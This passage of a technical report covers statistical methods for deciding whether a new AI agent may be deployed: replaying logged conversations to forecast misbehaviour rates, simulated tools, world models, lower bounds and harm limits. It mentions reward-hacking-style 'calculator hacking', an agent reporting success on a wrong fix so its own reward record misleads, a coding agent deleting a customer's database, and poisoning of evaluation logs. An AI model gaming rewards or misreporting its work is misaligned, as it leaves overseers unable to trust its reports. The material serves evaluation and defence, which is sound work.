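The factor r_old/r_own measures context shift, including changes in what users ask and in what the model wrote earlier in the conversation. The factor r_own/actual measures environment fidelity, or how closely the simulation reproduces the live system. One factor can be above 1 and the other below, so they may partly cancel.

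The largest errors arose mainly because the environment differed from the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, and have since fixed it.

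This is encouraging for replay, because engineers can improve a simulation before a release but can't collect conversations that haven't happened yet. The researchers also report that simulating several turns instead of one brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary tests. But successive versions of ChatGPT are fairly similar, and the researchers caution that context shifts may not stay small if a new model can do very different things.

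Older contexts gave worse forecasts. Forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Even a few weeks may matter, because a behaviour's weekly rate typically varied more under one model than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. The main forecasts used conversations from a long period, and the researchers now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

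### Simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' results. With GPT-5.5 as the new agent, they replayed about 120,000 logged tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

A language model that has to invent a tool's output can easily get details wrong, so the researchers gave the simulator four aids:

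- the original record of the task, so that a repeated command could return its original result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, another GPT-5.4-based model was given one real and one simulated ending of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When GPT-5.4 itself replayed the tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use.

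However, a realistic result can still be wrong. A simulated test report might show that a program passed when the real program would have failed, and a reader couldn't tell from the text. Missing support is also still a problem. When the new agent takes a different path, the log helps the simulator less because it doesn't show how the tools would have responded.

OpenAI now uses such forecasts before releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour made by replaying internal Codex tasks.

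### The rarest behaviour replay can detect

A behaviour has to appear in the sample before anyone can measure it. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in their audit. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, which leaves 0.5% for each. To meet that limit, a behaviour must have an expected count of about 20, because a count with that average falls below ten about 0.5% of the time. In the roughly 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, an expected count of 20 corresponds to one response in 35,000. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in those conversations.

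The assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten examples is hard to check. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, a single and fairly common behaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1.

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and it would barely affect the average reward. To look for such failures, the evaluator can replay risky contexts more often and give each sample less weight. If the evaluator samples them 50 times as often as other contexts, each sample gets one fiftieth of the weight. This is importance weighting again, but with probabilities that the evaluator chose and therefore knows. Replaying risky contexts more often doesn't help if the failure occurs only in contexts that no old conversation resembles.

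### Simulating whole episodes

To evaluate an agent over a whole episode, the shop needs to simulate how customers would respond to each of its actions. A world model is a program that learns from logs to predict such responses. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* introduces ADWM, which works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each logged observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers.
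2. During training, the program adds random noise to the next observation's numbers. A model learns to remove the noise, given the history and the agent's action. Starting from pure noise, it can then generate a new observation.
3. An adapter converts the generated numbers into a form that the candidate can read.
4. The candidate chooses an action, and the model generates the next observation and predicts the reward. This repeats until the model predicts that the episode has ended.
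5. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated episodes.

When a simulator generates text one token at a time, an early error can make the rest of the observation wrong. ADWM avoids this by generating each observation as a whole, but errors can still build up from one step to the next.

ADWM also steers each observation towards futures in which the candidate would be likely to take the actions that the model expects from the logs. The paper derives this steering from the importance weight but leaves out the old agent's probabilities. With the full weight, the steering would disappear, because the weights of the future actions average 1 after any observation. It should disappear, since a customer's next message can't depend on what the agent will do later.

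Without those probabilities, the steering can distort the simulation. Suppose a customer's next message is equally likely to be a routine request, which both agents always resolve alone, or a dispute, which the old agent resolves alone with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.8. The steering factor is 1 for the routine request and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for the dispute. At full strength, 76% of simulated messages would be routine instead of 50%. Full-strength steering is exact only if the old agent gave every possible course of action the same probability, although the paper calls it exact.

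The tests covered four sets of tasks. For each agent, the researchers made five versions by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared ADWM's ranking of the versions with their real results. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is perfect, and swapping two neighbours among the five gives 0.90.

| Task | ADWM | 95% interval | Self-normalised weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
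| Question answering | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Science experiments in text | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Household tasks, first agent | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Household tasks, second agent | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Online shopping | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Question answering, two agents together | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.00 | 0.13 |

ADWM was the only method with a positive correlation in every test. The episode weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and the paper attributes the good results of self-normalised weighting to ties caused by rounding. But the intervals for ADWM are very wide, and telling an agent from a partly random copy of itself is easier than comparing two competent agents. Removing the steering reduced the correlation for online shopping from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run, so steering may help with ranking even if it distorts the simulated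 episodes. The tests didn't check whether the estimated values were accurate, and a deployment gate needs accurate values.

Like replay with simulated tools, a world model needs logged examples of the actions the candidate would take. The old agent always handed disputes under £10 to a person, so the log doesn't show how those customers respond when an agent refuses a refund. A world model would still generate a response, probably based on larger disputes, and it would look as plausible as any other. The tests included agents that differed greatly, but no candidate whose actions were completely absent from the logs.

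### Correcting the grader with old ratings

The simplest way to correct a grader with old human ratings is to measure its average error on the old agent's replies and subtract that from the candidate's average score. This works only if the grader's average error is the same for both agents. Suppose the grader overrates refusals by 0.3 and scores all other replies correctly. If refusals make up 20% of the old agent's replies and 60% of the candidate's, this method subtracts 0.06 when it should subtract 0.18.

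*OTROPE* instead weights the old errors so that the old replies, as vectors, resemble the new ones. To choose the weights, it solves an optimal transport problem, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of vectors to another:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ · cᵢⱼ, where Σᵢ Γᵢⱼ = 1/N for every new reply j

Here cᵢⱼ is the distance between old reply i and new reply j, Γᵢⱼ is the weight that moves between them, and N is the number of new replies. Old reply i receives the total weight wᵢ = Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ, and the estimate is

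V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢ ( gᵢ − ĝᵢ ),

where ĝ is the grader's score and g the human rating. In the example, refusals would get 60% of the weight if their vectors lay close together, and the correction would be −0.18. As with the doubly robust estimator, there are two ways to succeed. The estimate approaches the true value as the data grow if either the grader becomes accurate or the reweighted old replies come to match the new ones.

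The main tests used human preferences between models' responses. A model's value was its win rate against a group of opponents, and the graders were groups of small language models. The table shows the average error over ten repetitions when learned weights combined the graders' scores.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
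| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Average correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| One large model as the only judge | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in each case, though its result for Claude varied widely between repetitions. The token probabilities were unavailable, so the two weighted methods used estimated weights and might have done better with the true ones.

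The choice of vectors can greatly affect the error. Replacing the vectors from a language model with simple word counts raised the error for GPT-4 from 0.029 to 0.114 when the graders were combined by majority vote, but reduced it from 0.049 to 0.013 when they were combined with learned weights. A shop without the true answer couldn't tell which vectors to use.

OTROPE also needs a form of support, in that every kind of reply the candidate writes must be close to old replies that people have rated. This takes a lot of data when there are many dimensions, because part of the error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of human ratings and d is the effective number of dimensions. If d is 10, halving that part of the error takes about 1,000 times as many ratings, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many. The method also applies only to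 single responses, not to long conversations.

### From a forecast to a guarantee

Replay, ADWM and OTROPE all produce best estimates, but the gate requires a lower bound. For replay, chance error is the easiest part to handle. If people score the candidate's replies to 1,000 randomly chosen contexts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid 95% lower bound on the average human score, which is 0.039 below the observed average. Human scoring also removes the automated grader's bias. However, the bound applies only to contexts from the old log and to the simulated tools.

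To extend it to live use, the shop needs a limit on context shift. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, bounds the error from testing a model on one set of responses when it would produce another. The same reasoning applies when the contexts change instead. Let d(x) be how often the candidate would face context x, d₀(x) how often it appears in the log, and r(x) the candidate's average reward there, between 0 and 1. Then

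| Σₓ ( d(x) − d₀(x) ) · r(x) | ≤ ½ Σₓ | d(x) − d₀(x) |

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. In the example with annoyed customers it is 0.2, so the shop would have to subtract 0.2 from its lower bound, although the true error was only 0.06.

The shop also has to know this distance before deployment. If a context is the full transcript and the two agents never write the same reply, the distance is 1 after the first reply and the bound is useless. To get a smaller distance, the shop needs an adequate summary of the transcript, which state-based methods also need, and a limit on how far the candidate could change that summary.

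When misbehaviour is rare, even a small distance can allow an error larger than the rate itself. A distance of 0.001 allows an error of 100 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate of hate in GPT-5.4's responses was 39 per 100,000. A limit on ratios is more useful. If no context is more than C times as common under the candidate as in the logs, the candidate's true rate is at most C times its rate on the logged contexts. This is the overlap condition applied to contexts instead of actions, and it fails if there are contexts that only the candidate would create, because then no finite C exists.

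The shop can avoid context shift within an episode by rerunning whole tasks from the start, if it can restore the original environment and measure the result automatically. The candidate then creates its own contexts, and the results are an ordinary sample of its performance on past tasks. This is possible for some programming tasks, but not for conversations with customers, who can't be restored to their earlier state.

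Another approach is to learn from past forecasting errors. For GPT-5.4, multiplying every forecast by four would have exceeded the actual rate in 19 of the 20 categories, all except calculator hacking. But one simulation produced all 20 forecasts, so they are not 20 independent tests.

If the errors for one behaviour over many releases were like random draws from the same source, the next error would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the largest of 19 earlier ones. Multiplying a forecast by that largest error would then give an upper bound on the misbehaviour rate with 95% confidence. OpenAI's study had three releases to compare with forecasts, which by the same reasoning would give 75% confidence. Each major change to the models or the simulation would also make it less safe to assume that the next error will resemble the earlier ones.

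## The deployment rule as a whole, tested on a coding agent

A tight lower bound is useless if the log is corrupt or if the old agent acted on information that nobody recorded. A deployment gate therefore has to run its checks in order. The team should write down every threshold before computing a bound, so that nobody can relax one to let a favoured candidate pass.

### The gate step by step

1. Check the log. It should contain every decision, its propensity, the versions of the model and tools in use, and a reward that the agent could not have written itself. If it doesn't, repair it or refuse the candidate.
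2. Review confounding. If the software saved the old agent's true propensities, continue. If not, compare the break-even Γ with the value agreed in advance, and collect randomised data if it falls short.
3. Measure the unsupported mass. If it is over the limit, remove the unsupported actions from the candidate or collect randomised data on them.
4. Check the precision. The importance weights show roughly how small an improvement the log could detect. If the team hopes for a smaller one, collect more data.
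5. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's improvement over the baseline. Continue if it exceeds the required margin, refuse if even the upper bound is below that margin, and otherwise collect more data.
6. Check the limits on harm, with a separate bound for each kind of harm and each group that needs protection. Refuse if the log shows that the candidate would break a limit, and collect more data if the log can't settle the question.

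A candidate that passes every step goes into a limited trial. When the gate's result is to collect more data, randomised data are best, because more records of the same kind don't help with confounding or missing support.

Each bound in the last two steps can keep its own 5% error rate, because a candidate that breaks a limit can pass only if the bound for that limit is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. The team needs a stricter rate for each bound only if it wants 95% confidence that all of them hold at once.

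One real dataset shows why the confounding review comes before the bound. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) compared a new policy with a random one. A standard method estimated that the new policy was worse by 0.96, with a 95% interval from 2.07 worse to 0.14 better, so a gate that used this method would not have approved the policy. A method that allows for confounding estimated that the new policy was better by 0.63, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.23 better. Nobody knows the true difference, but in simulations based on the same data, only the second method's intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

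### What the candidate has to beat

Published deployment rules use different thresholds. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, compare a bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's value with the baseline's average. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, require the candidate's lower bound to reach the baseline's upper bound. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* bounds the paired difference, (w − 1)R, and compares that bound with zero.

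The shop's candidate that resolves every routine request alone and hands over every dispute improves on the old agent by 0.025. The table shows roughly how many records would be needed to approve this candidate under each rule, using textbook bounds and 95% confidence overall.

| Threshold | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Baseline's average, treated as exact | 1,300 |
| Baseline's upper bound | 5,800 |
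| Zero, for the paired difference | 410 |

The baseline's average is a risky threshold because it is also subject to chance error. If that average came from a separate log of the same size, a candidate no better than the baseline would pass about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

Using the upper bound avoids that error but wastes data. Jagerman and colleagues' guarantee also covers only one check, but their algorithm checks after every record. It trains the new policy on the same records it uses to compute the bound, which makes the bound too high. Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid this by testing on new records in each round and requesting more data after a failure, but each round still adds another chance of approving a bad candidate by luck.

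Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, explain when the paired difference is easier to estimate than the candidate's value:

Var(difference) = Var(candidate) + Var(baseline) − 2 · Cov(candidate, baseline)

The difference has the smaller variance if the baseline's variance is less than twice the covariance. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the baseline produced the log, this means the candidate's value must be more than half the baseline's, which is true of any candidate worth deploying.

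They also subtract a constant β from every reward, which leaves the average difference unchanged if support holds. For the shop, the best β is about 0.57, which would cut the records needed from 410 to about 175. But if a share D of the candidate's decisions is unsupported, the subtraction raises the estimate by βD, as if each of those decisions earned β, so the shop should subtract β only after the candidate has passed the support check.

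*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* tested the paired difference on a log made from a dataset of handwritten digits. The candidate was better by about 0.17, and the gate could approve it after 657 logged records. A live A/B test needed only 440 records, but a candidate that might have been worse would have made 220 live decisions.

### A published gate for a coding agent's memory

*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes RL Developer Memory, a tool that stores past fixes for agents that write reinforcement-learning programs. When an agent encounters an error, the tool searches its store and returns a memory, reports that several fit about equally well, or abstains. A fixed formula ranks the memories. A learned policy rescores them in the background without changing what the agent receives.

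The gate decides whether the learned policy may handle some live cases. It has these conditions:

- The log contains a minimum number of records that count as support.
- The rate of false positives, meaning wrong memories offered as matches, is below a limit.
- The 95% lower bound on the learned policy's value exceeds an estimate of the fixed ranking's value by a margin.
- The 95th percentile of response time is below a limit.
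- The case is low-risk and doesn't involve memories about reinforcement-learning or control code.

If a condition fails, the gate either blocks the learned policy or leaves it running in the background. If all the conditions hold, the policy becomes eligible for a small live trial. This is a sensible outline, with a safe default, a lower bound and separate limits on errors and delay.

The paper writes the learned policy as π_b, a symbol that many other papers use for the logging policy. In this report's notation, the learned policy is the candidate π and the fixed ranking is the logging policy π₀.

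### Where the gate fails

The fixed ranking always puts the same memory first, so π₀ is 1 for that memory and 0 for every other. The learned policy gives every memory some probability, based on scores between 0 and 0.999:

π(m | x) = exp( score(m)/T ) / Σ exp( score/T )

If the temperature T were 1 and the search returned five memories, the top memory would have a probability of at most 40%, so at least 60% of the candidate's decisions would have no support.

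The gate's support check would not reveal this, because it counts logged records in which the chosen memory had a positive propensity. That propensity is always 1, so a longer log raises the count without reducing the unsupported mass. The weights would also look good, since none can exceed 1. If the candidate gave the top memory a probability of 0.3 every time, the effective sample size would equal the number of records. Only the average weight of 0.3 would show that 70% of the candidate's decisions were missing from the log.

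The gate relies on the doubly robust estimator. With this log, and for a large number of records, it becomes

V̂_DR ≈ average of [ π(top) · R + Σ π(m) · r̂(m) over all other memories m ]

The recorded rewards can correct the reward model only for the top memory. Rewards range from −1 for a false positive to 1 for a verified fix, so counting missing outcomes as zero isn't pessimistic. Suppose the top memory's average reward is 0.5, so the fixed ranking's value is also 0.5, and the reward model predicts 0.6 for the other memories.

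| Estimate of the learned policy's value | Result | Assumed reward for the unsupported 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | 0.15 | 0 |
| Self-normalised | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Doubly robust | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | −0.55 | −1 |
| Best case | 0.85 | 1 |

The gate computes its lower bound by resampling the doubly robust contributions, which accounts for chance differences between records but not for errors in the reward model. With enough records, the bound would approach 0.57 and the learned policy would pass if the margin were small, even though we can't tell from the log whether the policy's value is −0.55 or 0.85.

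The reward model bases its predictions on the scores the tool gives to memories. If the learned policy ranks by the same scores, the model will tend to predict high rewards for whatever the policy prefers. The limit on false positives has a similar weakness, because the log can only record errors for memories that the fixed ranking offered.

The tool's benchmark has a further problem. It had 200 cases, 160 about reinforcement learning and 40 about other programming problems. The tool made the right decision in all 160 reinforcement learning cases, or 80% of the total. In the other 40, which were low-risk, it abstained when it should have returned a memory. It recorded no feedback for those 40 cases, which appear to be the only ones in which the gate would let the learned policy act.

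Iscan lists as "Not supported" the claim that the learned policy is deployable. The tool collected data in the background, but nobody demonstrated a live trial. The learned policy also showed no accuracy gain because the fixed ranking still made every decision.

The six-step gate would stop at missing support and require randomised data. In low-risk cases with two plausible memories, the tool could show the second one 10% of the time and record the propensity. If the candidate would choose the second memory 70% of the time, the weights would be 7 for that memory and 0.33 for the first, and 1,000 records would have an effective sample size of about 200. Showing each memory half the time would raise the effective sample size to about 860.

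### What a bound on the average leaves out

Suppose a new coding agent completes more tasks than the old one but deletes a customer's database once in 100,000 episodes. If each deletion counts as one failed task, deletions lower the average reward by only 0.00001. Giving each deletion a reward of −10,000 doesn't help much, because the bound widens with the range of possible rewards. Even if the records are unweighted and include no deletions, the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound falls to 0.01 only after about 8.6 million records.

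A separate limit is simpler. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. It uses one reward for overall control of blood sugar and another for dangerously low blood sugar. If it can't find a policy that is unlikely to make low blood sugar more common, it keeps the doctor's settings. In simulations, it sometimes found an acceptable change after one month of data, and often did so after 100 to 150 days. The data requirement for a limit on harm depends on how rare the harm must be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

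n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3/p

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 episodes from the candidate itself, with none harmful. An agent with half that rate would complete them without a harmful episode only 22% of the time. A test designed to allow one harmful episode needs about 474,000 episodes.

Logs from another agent usually have to be larger. If no weight exceeds b, harm that the candidate would cause at rate p must appear in the log at a rate of at least p/b. In the worst case, the team therefore needs 3b/p clean records, or 1.2 million when b is 4. For the conversations with ten disputes, where b is about a million, the team needs roughly 300 billion. The log can be smaller if the old agent took the harmful actions more often than the candidate would, but the team would have to know in advance which actions those are.

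For harm that is less rare, a gate can bound the conditional value at risk, which is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. This measure needs graded outcomes, such as the cost of each mistake. With the shop's rewards of 0 and 1, the worst 5% of cases score 0 whichever agent handles them.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* estimates the whole distribution of rewards and calculates such measures from it. In contexts where the log doesn't support the candidate's action, it can assume the lowest possible reward. In its analysis, the error shrinks as quickly with a growing log as it does when bounding the average. But the error in the distribution is still multiplied by 20 for the worst 5% of cases and by 100 for the worst 1%. With 1,000 unweighted records, the distribution has a 95% margin of about 0.043, so the margin for the worst 5% is about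 0.86 when rewards range from 0 to 1. Reducing the margin for the worst 5% to 0.05 would take about 295,000 records.

Averages can also hide harm to a group, as they did for some users in the health-coaching study. To estimate results for a group that makes up 5% of customers as precisely as for all customers, the team needs a log 20 times as long, so it should name the groups before it plans the data collection.

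### Corrupted logs

A single false record can lead to a bad agent being approved. Suppose the old agent resolved disputes alone with probability 0.001 and the candidate would do so half the time. A false record of the old agent successfully resolving a dispute alone has a weight of 500, and adding it to 1,000 records raises the inverse-propensity estimate by about 0.5. With logarithmic smoothing at λ = 1/√n, the estimate rises by only about 0.09.

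Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), studied such attacks on tests that compare a lower bound with the baseline's value. "Seldonian" algorithms return a new policy only if it meets the user's safety requirements with high confidence. The attacker adds k invented episodes, each with the largest possible weight and a perfect reward. The tests used 1,500 real episodes from a small grid and a diabetes simulation, and in both the candidate was worse than the old policy.

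With self-normalised weights, one invented episode was enough for the bad candidate to pass. With plain weights it took 49. The plain version isn't necessarily more secure, because its bound started so far below zero that one episode couldn't raise it enough. Hoeffding's inequality explains the number. If b is the largest weight and is very large, the attack succeeds roughly when

b · k/(n + k) > b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) )

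The weight b cancels, so both simulations gave the same answer. For n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the smallest k that works is 49, or about 3% of the log. For a million real episodes it is about 1,225, or 0.1%. An attacker therefore needs a smaller share of false records when the log is larger.

Their defence, Panacea, caps the weights so that k false episodes can raise the bound by at most a chosen amount α. For plain weights the cap is

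c = α / [ √( ln(1/δ)/2n ) − √( ln(1/δ)/2(n + k) ) + k/(n + k) ]

With 1,500 episodes and α = 0.05, the cap is about 74 for one false episode, 7.4 for ten and 1.5 for fifty. The gate must then require the bound to beat the baseline by α. With a low cap, the gate will reject many good candidates. The team also has to know an upper limit on the number of false records.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied a subtler attack, in which the attacker makes small changes to existing records. Changing 3% to 5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340% in an HIV treatment task and more than 100% in mountain car. Self-normalised weighting was among the more robust of the five methods, although one invented episode had defeated it in the earlier study. The attacks differ because a small change to a recorded state can't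 create an episode with an enormous weight.

Part of the damage came from estimating the propensities, because the altered states made the model of the old policy inaccurate and so produced wrong weights. Saving the true propensities when the agent acts prevents this, provided the attacker can't edit them. Lobo and colleagues found the best records to attack by calculating how much a small change in each would move the estimate. A shop could use the same calculation to choose which records a person should check.

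Statistical filters can't reliably remove false rewards. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) studies policy evaluation when an attacker can replace a small random fraction of rewards with any value. It notes that genuine rewards may also be extreme, so clean and corrupted records are hard to tell apart. Deleting every unusual record would remove the rare failures that matter most to the deployment decision.

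For the same reason, an agent should not be able to write its own reward record. RL Developer Memory gives the maximum reward when a recorded resolution matches the top memory. If a coding agent copied a wrong fix from that memory and reported success, the memory could receive credit in the log for a verified fix. An honest mistake would have the same effect as an attack. A separate program should run the tests in an environment the agent can't change and write the result to a log the agent can't edit.

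### Changes after the log

Even an accurate log describes only the past, and conditions may change. Some changes, such as a different mix of cases, are easy to allow for because the log shows how each agent does on each type of case. The shop's candidate gains 1.5 percentage points on routine requests and 4 on disputes, so by these estimates it would be better under any mix of the two.

Changes in tools or staff can alter the success rates. The candidate hands every dispute to a person, and people currently succeed in 60% of disputes. If nothing else changed, that rate would have to fall below about 29% before the old agent became better. New kinds of case are more worrying. With the existing 1,000 records, the lower bound on the improvement is 0.009. If the candidate might fail every case of a new kind while the old agent succeeds, the guarantee of improvement disappears once such cases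 exceed 0.9% of the total.

The team can check for drift by using the first half of the log to predict the old agent's average in the second half. It should also set an expiry date for the log and rerun the gate after any change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

Deploying the candidate may change how users behave. If an agent grants refunds more readily, customers may make more claims. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats both rewards and how situations develop as responses to the deployed policy, and also allows a fraction of the records to be corrupt. Its data come from the environment as it responds to the policy in use, but a log from before the deployment can't contain the users' response to the candidate.

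### The limited trial

A trial tests the candidate with current users and tools. The software assigns a small share of customers to the candidate at random, which rules out confounding. Later contexts result from the candidate's own actions. The team can monitor its improvement over the old agent with a confidence sequence and return to the old agent as soon as the upper bound falls below zero.

The team can increase the share of customers during the trial if it uses a sequence like Molitor's and the software records each assignment probability. If outcomes arrive late, as the shop's reward does after seven days, the team should wait for them before expanding.

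The team needs a separate schedule for harm. After 3,000 episodes without harm, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful episodes is below 1 in 1,000, and after 30,000 that it is below 1 in 10,000. But if the rate is close to 1 in 1,000, the 27,000 episodes in between could include about 27 harmful ones. If that is unacceptable, the team should block the harmful action instead of measuring how often it happens, for instance by denying the coding agent permission to delete databases.

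A small trial can miss effects that appear only at full scale. If 1% of customers get an agent that hands more cases to staff, the staff will hardly notice, but at 100% the queues may grow and the handed-over cases may succeed less often. The team should expand in stages and keep a small random share of customers on the old agent. The team can then keep comparing the two agents, and the next candidate's gate will have a log with known propensities and support for both agents' actions.
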